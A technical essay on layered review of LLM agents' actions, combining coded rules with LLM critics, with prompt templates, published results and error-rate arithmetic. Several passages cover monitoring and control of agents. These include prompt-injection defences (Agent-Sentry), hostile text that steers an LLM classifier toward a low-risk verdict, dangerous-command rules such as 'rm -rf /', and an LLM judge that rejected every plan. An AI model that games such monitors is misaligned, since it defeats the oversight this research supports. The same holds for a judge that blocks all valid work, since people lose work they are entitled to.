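Some repetition is useful. A query that timed out, for example, may work on the second attempt. Retrying is safest when the action is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. A payment that isn't idempotent might go out twice if retried. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of long business tasks, checks that an idempotent retry has no additional business effect and leaves the agent's evaluation unchanged.

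An agent may also check a result by obtaining it in a second way. For example, counting orders from the payment records could expose an error in an earlier count, while rerunning the same query on the same data checks very little. The second call is equivalent to the first by design, so the reviewer can recognize it as a check only if the proposer states its purpose.

The critic prompt in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) separates two kinds of repetition. The agents perform tasks such as moving traffic between servers, and a second call to the same model reviews each action before it runs. If an earlier attempt failed because of a syntax error, such as an unexpected argument, and the agent has corrected it, the critic must approve the new attempt. It may reject a repetition only after a domain error, such as an unmet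 precondition.

For example, a command to shut down a server that still handles traffic will fail however often the agent sends it. Once the agent has moved the traffic elsewhere, the same command is correct, but the prompt doesn't mention this exception. A reviewer therefore needs to know why the earlier attempt failed and whether the cause remains.

The experiment could hardly test this rule, because an action with an unmet precondition ended the episode and left the agent no chance to repeat it. It did test the critic as a whole. These are the shares of 40 solvable tasks that the agents completed:

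| Model | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the critic clearly brought no large improvement. Invalid actions ended 66% of episodes with the critic and 67% without it. The share of episodes that ran out of calls rose from 0.6% to 15.0%, because every rejected proposal used up a call, and the agents used 1.8 times as many tokens. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that the critic read the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the servers. The models are also old and not trained for long reasoning. The critic mostly judged whether actions were valid, so these results are weak evidence of how well a model recognizes useless repetition.

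### Weighing gain against cost

An action that repeats nothing may still add more than it is worth. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* scores a workflow as αP − βC, where P is its performance, C is its running cost, and α and β set their relative importance. By this measure, a change is justified if

α · ΔP > β · ΔC

where ΔP is the expected gain in performance and ΔC the added cost.

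Suppose the shop forecasts 5,000 deliveries a night, and the ensemble in action 4 raises the nightly computing cost from $4 to $12. An accuracy gain of 0.1 percentage points means five more correct forecasts a night. If each is worth 20 cents to the shop, it would pay an extra $8 for a benefit of $1. The gain may also be due to chance, since on a test set of 5,000 orders it would be a difference of only five correct forecasts.

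The expected gain from a safeguard is the probability of a failure multiplied by the loss it would cause. If blank dates arrive one night in ten and cost the shop $50 each time, a step that catches them is worth $5 a night. The added cost should include upkeep and the chance that the new step fails, neither of which appears on a computing bill.

Often nobody knows the gain or the full cost, and the verdict then depends on who bears the burden of proof. If complexity counts as unjustified until someone has shown a sufficient benefit, the burden falls on the proposer. *LAGO* (2026), a system that builds up a library of reusable agents, works this way. It evaluates each new agent and admits it only if two scores reach their thresholds:

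admit if task value ≥ θ_task and novelty ≥ θ_nov

The task-value test asks whether the new agent does its job, and the novelty test whether the library already has one like it.

In OneFlow, the workflow designer in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, an LLM reviewer may fundamentally change another LLM's design only when it is "very sure that the designer's idea is not good" and has strong evidence. This rule suits a search that tests every workflow on sample questions, because a bad idea wastes only one of 20 rounds.

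In a live pipeline, a new component may stay for years without such a test, so the proposer should have to justify it. But gathering evidence for a single quick lookup could take more work than running it, so the reviewer should allow the lookup unless the reviewer can name what it repeats.

A specific failure that has already occurred, and that no other step catches, is good evidence for a safeguard. Safeguards should not have to show a measured rise in accuracy, because one like the delivery-date check improves nothing on most nights.

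### A review prompt

The following prompt lets a reviewer apply these distinctions. The proposer must supply a purpose with each action, and the surrounding code fills in the fields in braces.

```
You review one proposed action before it takes effect. Code has already
checked its format, permissions, budget and preconditions.
Judge only redundancy and complexity.
```

Task: {task}
Proposed action and its purpose: {proposal}
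Existing components, with code or description: {components}
Earlier actions, results and errors: {history}
Known gains, costs and what a gain is worth: {measurements}

To judge an action redundant, the LLM reviewer must name the earlier action or existing component that already achieves the same effect. If it cannot name one, the action is not redundant. The reviewer must also name any case that only the proposed action would handle. A retry after a temporary error, a corrected call, a call repeated after a relevant change, and an independent check are not redundant.

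When judging complexity, the LLM review should state the expected gain, the evidence for it, and the added burden, including running time and upkeep. A lasting component needs either a measured gain or a specific failure that nothing else catches, while a single cheap call needs neither.

The LLM reviewer returns one of four verdicts on a proposed action. It returns REJECT if the action is redundant, lacks the evidence it needs, or has drawbacks that clearly outweigh its benefits. It returns REVISE if a simpler change would bring the same benefits, and ESCALATE if the answer depends on a fact or priority it does not have. Otherwise, it returns APPROVE.

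Return JSON with these fields: redundant_with, only_new_action_handles,
gain, evidence, added_cost, verdict, reason.
```

Here are the answers a correct reviewer would give for the last three actions in the shop's pipeline, written by hand rather than by a model:

| Field | Action 3: `unique_orders` | Action 4: ensemble | Action 5: date check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `redundant_with` | `clean_ids` | None | None |
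| `only_new_action_handles` | Nothing | Nothing | Blank delivery dates |
| `gain` | None | 0.1 points of accuracy | Keeps blank dates out of the forecasts |
| `evidence` | Both steps remove the same orders | Test results | A supplier has begun to send blank dates |
| `added_cost` | One more step every night | Computing cost triples | One short step every night |
| `verdict` | REJECT | REJECT | APPROVE |

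The second field guards against superficial matches. If `clean_ids` compared only order numbers, while `unique_orders` also caught the same order sent under two numbers, the new step would not be redundant. The reviewer can reach a verdict on action 4 only if the shop has said what accuracy is worth. Otherwise, the reviewer should escalate.

If the LLM names the matching component, code can also check that the component exists, and a stricter prompt could require a quotation from it. The prompt in *ET-Agent* allows only "yes" or "no" answers, which are enough to label training data but don't tell a proposer what to change.

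The system also needs a default for answers that code cannot parse. *SPIN* treats the task as unfinished and lets the agent continue. A two-stage critic could likewise approve the action, since the action has already passed the hard constraints and the remaining risk is mostly waste.

### Testing by removal

A reviewer's verdict is an opinion about what would happen without the action. A removal test measures the effect of a component by running the workflow with and without it on the same inputs and comparing results and costs. If the workflow calls a model, each version needs several runs so that ordinary variation isn't mistaken for an effect of the removal.

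*Eta Given Delta* (2026) applies a similar idea to single tool calls. It defines a call's marginal tool utility by the call's effect on the expected correctness of the final answer, and counts the call as useful if that effect is positive. Estimating the effect takes repeated runs, because one run can't show whether the agent would have reached the same answer without the call. This kind of test is therefore more practical for lasting components than for every call.

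Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANTA*, tested the parts of a system that assembles a team of agents for each task. One LLM plans the team, and another reads the record of its collaboration and can trigger a repair, such as adding an agent to check the answer. A memory carries lessons from one run to the next. They compared versions of the system on 120 tasks:

| Version | Tasks solved | Tokens per run |
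|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 71.7% | 100,315 |
| Fixed initial team instead of a planned one | 57.5% | 112,040 |
| No repairs | 60.8% | 72,105 |
| Memory no longer updated | 67.5% | 102,620 |
| No memory | 66.7% | 78,356 |

The system solved fewer tasks and used more tokens without the planner, even though the planner looks like overhead. Repairs raised success by about 11 points and token use by 39%. The memory raised token use by 28% and success by five points, or six tasks in 120, a gain that could be chance. A reviewer would have had trouble predicting these results from a description of the design.

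Removal tests can mislead when two components do the same job. Removing either one changes nothing, so both seem unnecessary, but removing both eliminates the function. The tester has to remove one and then test again.

The inputs must also include the failures that a safeguard exists to catch. *LAGO* removes rarely used agents. *TacoMAS* (2026), which changes a team of agents during a task, removes agents whose contribution scores stay low. Either policy could remove the delivery-date check.

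### Whether added structure pays

A reviewer should know roughly how often extra structure helps. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* took multi-agent workflows and had a single agent play all the roles in one conversation. The results below, in percent, are for workflows designed by AFlow, an automatic search method, and run with GPT-4o-mini. "Plain prompt" means asking the model directly.

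| Benchmark | Plain prompt | Separate agents | One agent, all roles | Cost, separate agents | Cost, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.1 | 90.1 | 91.1 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| MBPP (programming) | 72.6 | 78.8 | 78.8 | $0.39 | $0.28 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 87.0 | 93.6 | 92.9 | $1.13 | $0.70 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 51.3 | 55.6 | 53.8 | $2.34 | $2.04 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 71.1 | 72.1 | 68.4 | $1.44 | $0.53 |
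| DROP (reading) | 66.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 | $0.77 | $0.35 |

The paper concludes that one agent can match several, although in this comparison the single agent scored up to 3.7 points lower on four of the six benchmarks. With OneFlow's leaner workflows, it did as well as multiple agents or slightly better on all six.

The savings come from reusing the model's stored computation for text it has already read, but the dollar figures are estimates that assume perfect reuse. In measured runs on HumanEval with an open model, Qwen-3 8B, AFlow's workflow took 53.5 seconds with one agent and 55.0 with several, while OneFlow's took 4.8 and 4.3 seconds.

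This experiment removed the separation between agents and kept the steps. Compared with the plain prompt, the steps added one point on HumanEval and HotpotQA and 17 points on DROP. On DROP, just telling the model to reason step by step achieved 12.7 of those 17 points.

OneFlow also comes closest to testing an LLM that reviews workflows for cost. Its reviewer receives the measured accuracy and cost of the best earlier workflows, as well as the code. With GPT-4o-mini, OneFlow's workflows cost less than AFlow's on all six benchmarks, and were more accurate on three and less accurate on the other three. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, they cost more than AFlow's on two. OneFlow also changed the designer's instructions, and the paper gives no results without the reviewer, so the reviewer's share of the savings is unknown.

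In tests with a newer model, Gemma 4, whether extra agents helped depended heavily on the task. Huang and colleagues compared a single agent with a group of agents that debate. The group used about nine times as many tokens and raised the average score over five benchmarks from 59.3% to 65.5%. On BrowseComp, which requires difficult web searches, success rose from 34.4% to 61.1%. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, success fell from 41.1% to 21.1%. A reviewer with a general preference for simple designs would have been right about WorkBench but badly wrong about BrowseComp.

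### A judge that never approves

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) built an agent with a review structure close to that of a two-stage critic. Coded checks, called gates, first examine a plan or an answer, and an LLM judge reviews only what passes. Among other things, the gates reject plans with duplicate subtasks. The judge then assesses whether the steps would answer the question if each one succeeded.

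Their pilot study used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and five questions that each require four linked facts. Some runs repeated the same tool call until the provider cut them off, and the table counts these crashes as failures.

| Configuration | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 10 | 0 |
| Agent with planner | 10 | 0 |
| Agent with coded checks | 10 | 8 |
| Agent with coded checks and planner | 10 | 1 |
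| Agent with coded checks, planner and LLM judges | 7 | 4 |

In the last configuration, the judge reviewed the plan in five runs and rejected it every time. The agent then answered without a plan and got four of the five right. The researchers switched the plan judge off in the other two runs, and both failed. Across all runs with coded checks, 1 of the 12 that executed a plan was correct, compared with 12 of the 15 that executed none.

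The judge's results don't show that it can tell a bad plan from a good one, because it rejected every plan. Blocking them all seems to have been right, since the plans were harmful, but a judge that always rejects has a miss rate of zero and would have a false-rejection rate of 100% on any set of good plans. The judge repeatedly objected that the plan did not guarantee that one thing was the same as another. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so no revision could have met this objection. Removing the planner produced the same outcomes with 11.8 model calls per run instead of 14.8.

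The comparison therefore tests the effect of removing the planner, but it is a weak test. Without a planner, the second pass over the questions exactly repeated the first, and the runs with rejected plans had the same outcomes again, so the 12 successes are four questions answered three times each. Afoud and Wu also report exact repeats for the configuration with coded checks and a planner, which is hard to reconcile with one success in ten runs.

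The plans also had few steps in which to succeed, because four subtasks shared a budget of twelve. In exploratory runs with larger models, planning helped agents that had no coded checks. On such tasks, a judge that rejected every plan could do harm.

It is also unclear how much the gates contributed to the jump from zero to eight correct answers. The same configurations had separate code that returned the stored result of any repeated call and warned the agent. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this code alone may have prevented the endless repetition, in which case a simple rule against repeated calls produced much of the improvement.

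The judges also reviewed answers, and their one useful catch was an agent that had submitted a literal placeholder as its answer. The researchers later wrote a gate for this in three lines of code. They suggest using an LLM judge during development and writing a rule for each problem it catches repeatedly, which would leave the judge with the questions that require understanding the content.

### Systems that come close, and a test that is missing

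No published system appears to give an LLM critic exactly these two criteria after a rule check, and none reports separate error rates for redundancy and complexity. PROCTOR, the prompt-rewriting system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, has the same order of code and model, but its purpose is to stop corrupted or overfitted prompts. Ali and Tseng (2026), in *Reward-Driven LLM Agent Workflows*, name redundant tool calls among the problems their critic should solve, but highlight its effect on hallucinations. Other systems cover part of the task:

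| System | What it judges | How it differs from a two-stage critic |
|---|---|---|
| OneFlow | Whether a workflow costs too much | An LLM revises the workflow and does not block it |
| *LAGO* | Whether a new agent is useful and novel | The decision rests on numerical thresholds |
| *TacoMAS* | Whether an agent still contributes | It removes agents after they have run |
| *SPIN* | Whether the agent can already answer | It ends the run and does not reject single actions |

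*Reliability by Architecture* (2026), a study of agents that set up physics simulations, includes a test that would suit the LLM stage. The researchers prepared 12 pairs of inputs. One input in each pair was valid, and the other contradicted a stated requirement that the coded checks did not cover, so both passed those checks. The researchers decided beforehand that the LLM critic had to find at least 10 of the contradictions, approve at least 11 of the valid inputs unchanged, and edit nothing beyond the defect. The critic found all 12 contradictions but still failed the test, and the researchers left the critic out of their main results. A test with only defective inputs would have given it a perfect score for detection.

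To test for redundancy, a tester could propose adding `unique_orders` to two pipelines, only the first of which contains `clean_ids`. To test for complexity, the tester could propose the same ensemble twice, with a measured gain of 0.1 points the first time and 5 points the second. The reviewer should reject the first proposal in each pair and approve the second. A reviewer that rejects both, as the plan judge in *VReAct* probably would, has a paired discrimination of zero.

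## Combining the two verdicts: order, cost and error rates

If each stage can only veto, an action goes ahead only when both stages pass it. If each verdict depends only on the proposal, the same actions pass whichever stage runs first. But the order affects how much a review costs, how long it takes and what feedback the proposer receives.

### What order changes

Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing access rules, follows the same logic. It allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and no policy forbids it. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that Cedar's designers used automated reasoning to prove that the order of evaluation never affects the decision. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes the same scheme for agents' tool calls.

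An LLM reviewer meets the condition only roughly. Its verdict can vary between runs, so changing the order of the stages preserves an action's chance of approval but may change the verdict. The verdict can also depend on the information the reviewer has about the other stage. The review prompt for the shop's pipeline states that code has already checked the budget, which would be false if the model ran first.

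The system's state can also change during a review. A model may take seconds to answer, and another agent could spend the rest of the budget in that time. Rules that depend on changing state should therefore run again just before execution, which adds almost no overhead. Alternatively, the rule stage can reserve the money, as *ToolFence* does, and release it if the reviewer rejects the query.

Running the rules first saves a model call whenever a rule rejects, and gives the agent a specific problem to fix. Suppose the LLM reviewed the shop's $120 query first and rejected it as wasteful. The agent might rewrite the query to justify its purpose, and find out about the $50 limit only on the next attempt. The two orders can therefore lead to different actions over a whole run, even if they give the same verdict on every proposal.

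The workflow software company Temporal publishes a pattern with the opposite order, *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*. It checks messages from users, not agents' actions. A model first labels each message "safe", "review" or "block". Unless the label is "block", code then searches the message for banned keywords, phone numbers and email addresses, and blocks it if it finds any. In the published example, the model labels a friendly product review "safe", but the code blocks it because it contains an email address. The final record includes the model's original verdict and reasoning.

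No message with an email address gets through, whichever check runs first. Temporal calls the model on every message, so it collects cases in which the model passed something that a rule forbids. These cases are examples of the model's mistakes, but they can't be used to calculate its error rate because the code skips the rules whenever the model blocks. A critic that runs its rules first can collect better data with few extra model calls by also sending the reviewer a small random sample of rule-breaking proposals, which stay blocked whatever the reviewer decides.

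### The formulas, with 1,000 proposals

Three formulas describe the combined critic when the rules run first:

cost per proposal = c_R + (1 − r)c_L

false-rejection rate = 1 − (1 − a_R)(1 − a_L)

miss rate = m_R × m_L

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| c_R | Cost of checking the rules | $0.0001 |
| c_L | Cost of one LLM review | $0.01 |
| r | Share of all proposals that the rules reject | 14% |
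| a_R | Share of good actions that the rules reject | 2.5% |
| a_L | Share of good actions passed by the rules that the LLM rejects | 5% |
| m_R | Share of bad actions that the rules pass | 40% |
| m_L | Share of bad actions passed by the rules that the LLM also passes | 25% |

The rules check every proposal, but the model reviews only those the rules pass. A good action has to pass both stages, so its chance of being wrongly rejected is one minus the product of its chances of passing each stage. A bad action gets through only if both stages miss it.

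Both a_L and m_L must be measured on actions that the rules have already passed. A reviewer's miss rate on all bad actions may be lower than m_L, since the two stages may miss the same ones.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 800 are good and 200 are bad:

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 800 | 200 |
| Rejected by the rules | 20 | 120 |
| Sent to the LLM | 780 | 80 |
| Rejected by the LLM | 39 | 60 |
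| Allowed to go ahead | 741 | 20 |

The cost per proposal is $0.0001 + 0.86 × $0.01 = $0.0087, or $8.70 for all 1,000 proposals. If the LLM ran first, the total would be between $10.00 and $10.10. The false-rejection rate is 1 − 0.975 × 0.95 = 7.4%, or 59 of the 800 good actions. The miss rate is 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%, or 20 of the 200 bad actions.

Adding a stage that can only veto never lowers the false-rejection rate or raises the miss rate. In this example, adding the LLM to the rules stops 60 more bad actions but also blocks 39 more good ones. The LLM is worth adding if the harm from 60 misses exceeds the harm from 39 false rejections plus the $8.60 cost of model calls.

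The answer depends heavily on how common bad actions are. If only 20 of the 1,000 proposals were bad and the error rates stayed the same, the LLM would stop six more bad actions and block about 48 more good ones. A miss would then have to do at least eight times as much harm as a false rejection to justify the LLM review. Missing an extra deduplication step that costs pennies a night would do far less harm than that.

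### When rules can also approve

Some systems save far more than the 13% in this example, because their rules can approve an action as well as reject it. The model then sees only the cases that the rules leave undecided. *BACGUARD* (2026), which checks access-control requests, compared such a design with two that rely on LLMs throughout. These are the results for a run of 55 requests:

| Design | LLM calls | Cost | Median delay |
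|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, with an LLM for unclear cases | 3.9 | $0.003 | About 1 ms |
| One LLM agent | 32.7 | $0.029 | 1.39 s |
| Several LLM agents | 65 | $0.067 | 2.9 s |

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and co-authors, 2026) uses a similar division to defend agents against prompt injection. A classifier first labels each action "allow", "block" or "ambiguous", based on the sequence of calls and the source of each argument. A list of known values from trusted sources then clears some of the ambiguous actions, and an LLM judges the rest. The system blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs.

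A two-stage critic that checks for redundancy can't skip as many LLM reviews as one that checks authorization. Rules can establish that a request is authorized, but an action that breaks no hard constraint may still be useless, so the LLM has to review it. It would be reasonable to exempt reads that use few resources, because even a redundant one wastes little.

The LLM doesn't review actions that a rule has already approved, so a broad approval rule can disable the LLM stage. Anthropic found that nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules allowing shell commands. Most of these rules allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which practically allows everything. Claude Code's auto mode therefore ignores such broad approvals.

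### AgentTrust: rules alone and with a model

The first version of *AgentTrust*, from May 2026, shows how adding an LLM to a set of rules affects error rates in practice. The system checks shell commands, file operations, network requests and similar actions for danger rather than redundancy.

Its code first undoes nine kinds of disguise, such as hiding the delete command `rm` in a variable. It then searches for 42 risky patterns and applies 170 rules. The verdict is "allow", "warn", "review" or "block". "Warn" lets the action run, while "review" sends it to a person or a further check.

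Chenglin Yang, the system's author, tested it on 300 scenarios used during development and on 630 written separately. Many scenarios closely resemble each other. For example, `rm -rf ./node_modules` deletes a folder of downloaded packages and should pass, while `rm -rf /` is a command to delete everything on the machine. When the 630 scenarios exposed gaps in the rules, Yang added rules and kept those scenarios in the test, so the results don't show how well the rules would work on new cases.

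The hybrid version runs the rules first, and a "block" from them is final. Everything else goes to DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, and the stricter of the two verdicts applies, so neither stage can undo the other's rejection.

| Scenarios | Version | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Misses | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Rules only | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.72 ms |
| 300 | LLM only | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1,345 ms |
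| 300 | Hybrid | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1,461 ms |
| 630 | Rules only | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 2.04 ms |
| 630 | LLM only | 85.1% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 1,271 ms |
| 630 | Hybrid | 90.5% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 8.6 ms |

The larger set contains 344 actions that the system should block and 188 that it should allow, so the percentages mean that the model cut misses from 22 to 1 and raised false alarms from 4 to 9. On the smaller set, misses fell from 7 to 1 and false alarms rose from 3 to 12. Yang reports a roughly tenfold cut in missed attacks, but the paper's results give a factor of about 7 on the smaller set and 21 on the larger. Neither factor is precise, because one more miss would have halved it.

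The share of correct verdicts fell on both sets. Yang says this is because both contain more safe actions than dangerous ones, so the extra false alarms outweigh the extra catches. That can't be right for the larger set, which has 344 dangerous actions and 188 safe ones.

Most of the loss must come from actions labelled "warn". On the larger set, the hybrid gave 31 fewer correct verdicts than the rules, and only five of those were new false alarms on safe actions. The hybrid kept every block the rules had made, so it must have changed a correct verdict on at least 26 of the 98 "warn" actions, blocking them or sending them for review when they should have run with a warning.

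The 4.8% false-alarm rate is therefore not a false-rejection rate. It leaves out the "warn" actions that the hybrid stopped and includes safe actions that ran with an unnecessary warning. It probably understates how much the hybrid disrupted the agent's work.

The median delay of 8.6 ms is also misleading. The rules settled about half of the 630 actions in roughly 2 ms each, while the others waited about 1.6 seconds on average for the model. Yang deliberately included a larger share of dangerous actions than an agent would normally propose, so in ordinary work the rules would block very little and almost every action would have to wait for the model.

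Yang also ran a pilot on the 300 scenarios in which the model reviewed only actions that the rules had marked "warn" or "review". This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses with about 30% of the increase in false alarms, or roughly two misses and six false alarms. The method depends on the rules flagging doubtful cases. It would not catch redundant steps like `unique_orders`, because the rules would pass them as normal and the model would never review them.

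The second version of *AgentTrust*, from June 2026, lets the model make a verdict stricter only if the model's stated confidence exceeds a threshold. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, misses on the 630 scenarios fell from 6.1% to 0.9%, false alarms stayed at 2.1%, and correct verdicts rose from 95.4% to 98.3%. The threshold has to suit the model. A GPT model flagged ambiguous actions more readily, so it needed a stricter threshold.

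Both the judge and the method changed between the versions, so the threshold may not account for all of the improvement. In a separate test without rules, DeepSeek raised false alarms on 31.0% of harmless actions and Sonnet 4.6 on none. A better model alone might have prevented many of the false alarms.

### Letting the model overrule a rule

A reviewer with the power to overrule could rescue good actions from bad rules, such as the faulty airline baggage check. But it could also release bad actions that the rules had caught. If it does this for a share v of those actions, the miss rate becomes

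m_R × m_L + (1 − m_R)v

In the invented example, a v of 5% would release six of the 120 bad actions that the rules had stopped, raising total misses from 20 to 26. Overruling does the most harm where the rules are most reliable. If a rule catches every attempt to delete a production table, overruling raises its miss rate from zero to v.

An attacker can also try to raise v. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that hostile text in a request could cause an LLM to classify the request as low-risk. It recommends using coded logic as the authoritative signal and treating the LLM's classification as an optional input that code checks again. The guidance covers which actions need a person's approval, but the same weakness would affect a reviewer that could lift a ban.

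The second *AgentTrust* paper reports contrary results on 189 actions unlike those the rules were written for. The rules were right less than half the time and raised false alarms on 22.4% of the harmless actions. Adding a model that could only make verdicts stricter brought accuracy to about 78%, while strong models alone reached about 85%. The combination did worse because the model could not undo the rules' false alarms. Yang therefore recommends relying mainly on the model for unfamiliar actions and treating the rules as advice.

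The two recommendations apply to different kinds of rule. Many of AgentTrust's rules are text patterns that suggest danger, and these can match harmless commands. A ban on deleting production tables specifies the forbidden result directly, so it is just as valid for an unfamiliar task. A critic can therefore prevent the reviewer from overriding hard constraints and pass weaker patterns to the reviewer as evidence. If a hard constraint blocks good work, its owner should correct the rule for all future cases.

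### What follows a rejection

In Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, part of a toolkit for building agents, the agent receives an explanation whenever a policy denies a tool call. The agent can then revise the call, try something else or give up.

In *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture*, Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues (2026) limit revisions in a system whose agents recommend adjustments to the machining of titanium rotor blades. A critic checks whether each recommendation answers the request, whether a tool produced every number, whether sources support the stated constraints, and whether the adjustments are within safe bounds. It can accept the recommendation, ask for a revision or escalate.

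Each request gets at most L reviews. If the recommendation fails the last one, the critic escalates it to the engineer instead of accepting it. The engineer also receives the failed checks and a list of the information needed to resolve them.

Hoang and colleagues tested the critic on 75 questions with six models, running each question with and without it. In 423 of the 450 pairs, they removed hints about which tools the agent needed. The average score for choosing the right tools, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.29 to 0.67 with the critic. Among the pairs with hints removed where the agent alone missed a required tool, 61% of the runs with the critic called every required tool. The runs without a critic had no chance to retry, so the gain reflects extra attempts as well as the critic's judgement. The experiment also addresses missing steps rather than redundant ones.

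Allowing more attempts helps good and bad proposals alike. With the invented rates from the 1,000-proposal example, a good action has a 7.4% chance of rejection on each attempt and a 0.04% chance of being rejected three times in a row. A bad action has a 10% chance of passing on each attempt and a 27% chance of passing at least once in three. These figures assume that attempts are independent. A reviewer will probably judge a close variant much as it judged the original, which would make both effects smaller. At the rule stage, resubmitting an action helps only if the new version no longer triggers the rule.

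Revisions also use up the savings from running the rules first. The critic in the example rejects 239 of 1,000 proposals. If the proposer revises each one up to twice and the revisions are rejected at the same rates, the critic performs about 1,300 reviews, which cost $11.30 instead of $8.70. The proposer's model calls add to that cost.

*Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an invoice-processing agent's proposals and can repeat the LLM review without changing the proposal. Code first verifies that values came from the right documents and that the agent skipped no required check. An LLM then compares the case with the company's written rules. If it suspects a violation, it evaluates the case twice more, and the system reports the violation only if all three evaluations agree. Ambiguous cases count as compliant. A case that scores below 60% for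 compliance does not reach the next stage, which corrects known errors.

Requiring all three evaluations to agree before rejecting reduces false rejections but increases misses. If the evaluations were independent, a false-rejection rate a_L of 5% would fall to about 0.01%, while a miss rate m_L of 25% would rise to 58%. Evaluations by the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the real changes would be smaller. Omran and colleagues say that the triple check greatly reduces false positives, but they report no error rates.

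This tendency to approve suits a review of redundancy and complexity, but it would be a poor choice for destructive actions, which is another reason to check those with rules.

When the budget runs out, the next step depends on whether the task requires the action. The agent can keep the existing model if the critic keeps rejecting the ensemble of three forecasting models. But if the critic keeps rejecting the delivery-date check, the agent should escalate, because dropping the check would let blank dates into the forecasts.

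Escalation to a person works only if it is rare. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. AWS recommends showing the person the proposed action and its possible consequences, along with the agent's reasoning and data sources. It also recommends a deadline, after which the request goes to someone else or the system falls back on a safe default, usually blocking. For the date check, the shop could hold back orders with blank dates until someone answers, because blocking the new step is not the safe choice there.

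## Whether rules and LLM reviewers miss the same actions

In the example of 1,000 proposals, the rules pass 80 of the 200 bad actions and the reviewer passes 20 of those 80, so the critic misses 20. If the reviewer would also have caught all 120 that the rules stopped, its miss rate on all 200 bad actions would be 10%. Someone who knew only the separate miss rates, 40% for the rules and 10% for the reviewer, might multiply them and expect the critic to miss 4%, or eight bad actions instead of 20.

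The share of bad actions that both the rules and the reviewer miss equals the product of their separate miss rates only if their errors are independent, meaning that the reviewer misses the same share of bad actions whether or not the rules caught them.

### How shared difficulty raises joint misses

Two checks can miss the same actions without influencing each other, because some actions are hard for both. Suppose 80 of 100 bad actions are easy and 20 are hard. Each check catches every easy action and misses a random half of the hard ones, so each has a miss rate of 10%. Each hard action has a one in four chance of passing both checks, so both will miss five actions on average, rather than the one you would expect from multiplying their miss rates.

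The correlation between two checks' errors measures this overlap. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the checks always miss the same actions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to calculate how often two models err together:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation. In the example with hard and easy actions, a correlation of 0.44 adds four percentage points to the 1% obtained by multiplying the separate rates. The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two separate rates.

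Rules and LLM reviewers may miss different actions. The second *AgentTrust* paper points out that a command to read a stored password looks the same whether the purpose is debugging or theft. A rule that matches text cannot distinguish the two cases, but an LLM might infer the purpose from other details. However, an LLM may overlook a dangerous pattern that a rule always catches.

### A test on 1,119 actions

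In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026), Yang measured the overlap between the actions that rules miss and those that LLM reviewers miss. The study used 1,119 agent actions, such as shell commands and network requests, labeled "allow", "warn" or "block".

| Collection | Actions | Labelled "block" | Relation to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 300 | 129 | Used to tune the rules |
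| Independent | 630 | 344 | Exposed gaps that led to new rules |
| External | 189 | 87 | Covers areas such as cloud services that the rules do not target |
| Total | 1,119 | 560 | |

The rule layer had 174 regular expressions (text search patterns). The four LLM judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the threat. No attacker adapted the actions to get past the checks.

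The rules come from *AgentTrust*, whose sole author is also Yang. The software is open source, but commercial licences are available on request, so Yang has an interest in showing that its rules are useful. All three collections come from the same project. However, Yang released the verdicts and analysis scripts and listed seven conclusions withdrawn during the analysis.

As in AgentTrust, a check can also escalate an action by answering "review", so Yang counted misses in two ways. An escalation is a catch in the lenient count but a miss in the strict count. A warning is a miss in both.

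### Measuring overlap in layers

Yang's measure, n_mult, expresses the joint miss rate as a number of independent layers. Let g be the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two checks is √(p₁p₂). If n independent layers each missed a share g of bad actions, all of them together would miss gⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate and solving for n gives

n_mult = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

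Two checks with independent errors score 2. The lowest possible score, or floor, occurs under perfect coupling, when the other check also misses everything that the more accurate one misses:

floor = ln(smallest separate miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor is 1 if the separate miss rates are equal and higher if they differ. A score therefore means little without its floor.

Here are two pairs from the study, using the lenient count:

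| | Rules and Opus | Haiku and Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Separate miss rates | 13.4% and 10.5% | 10.5% and 10.5% |
| Geometric mean, g | 11.9% | 10.5% |
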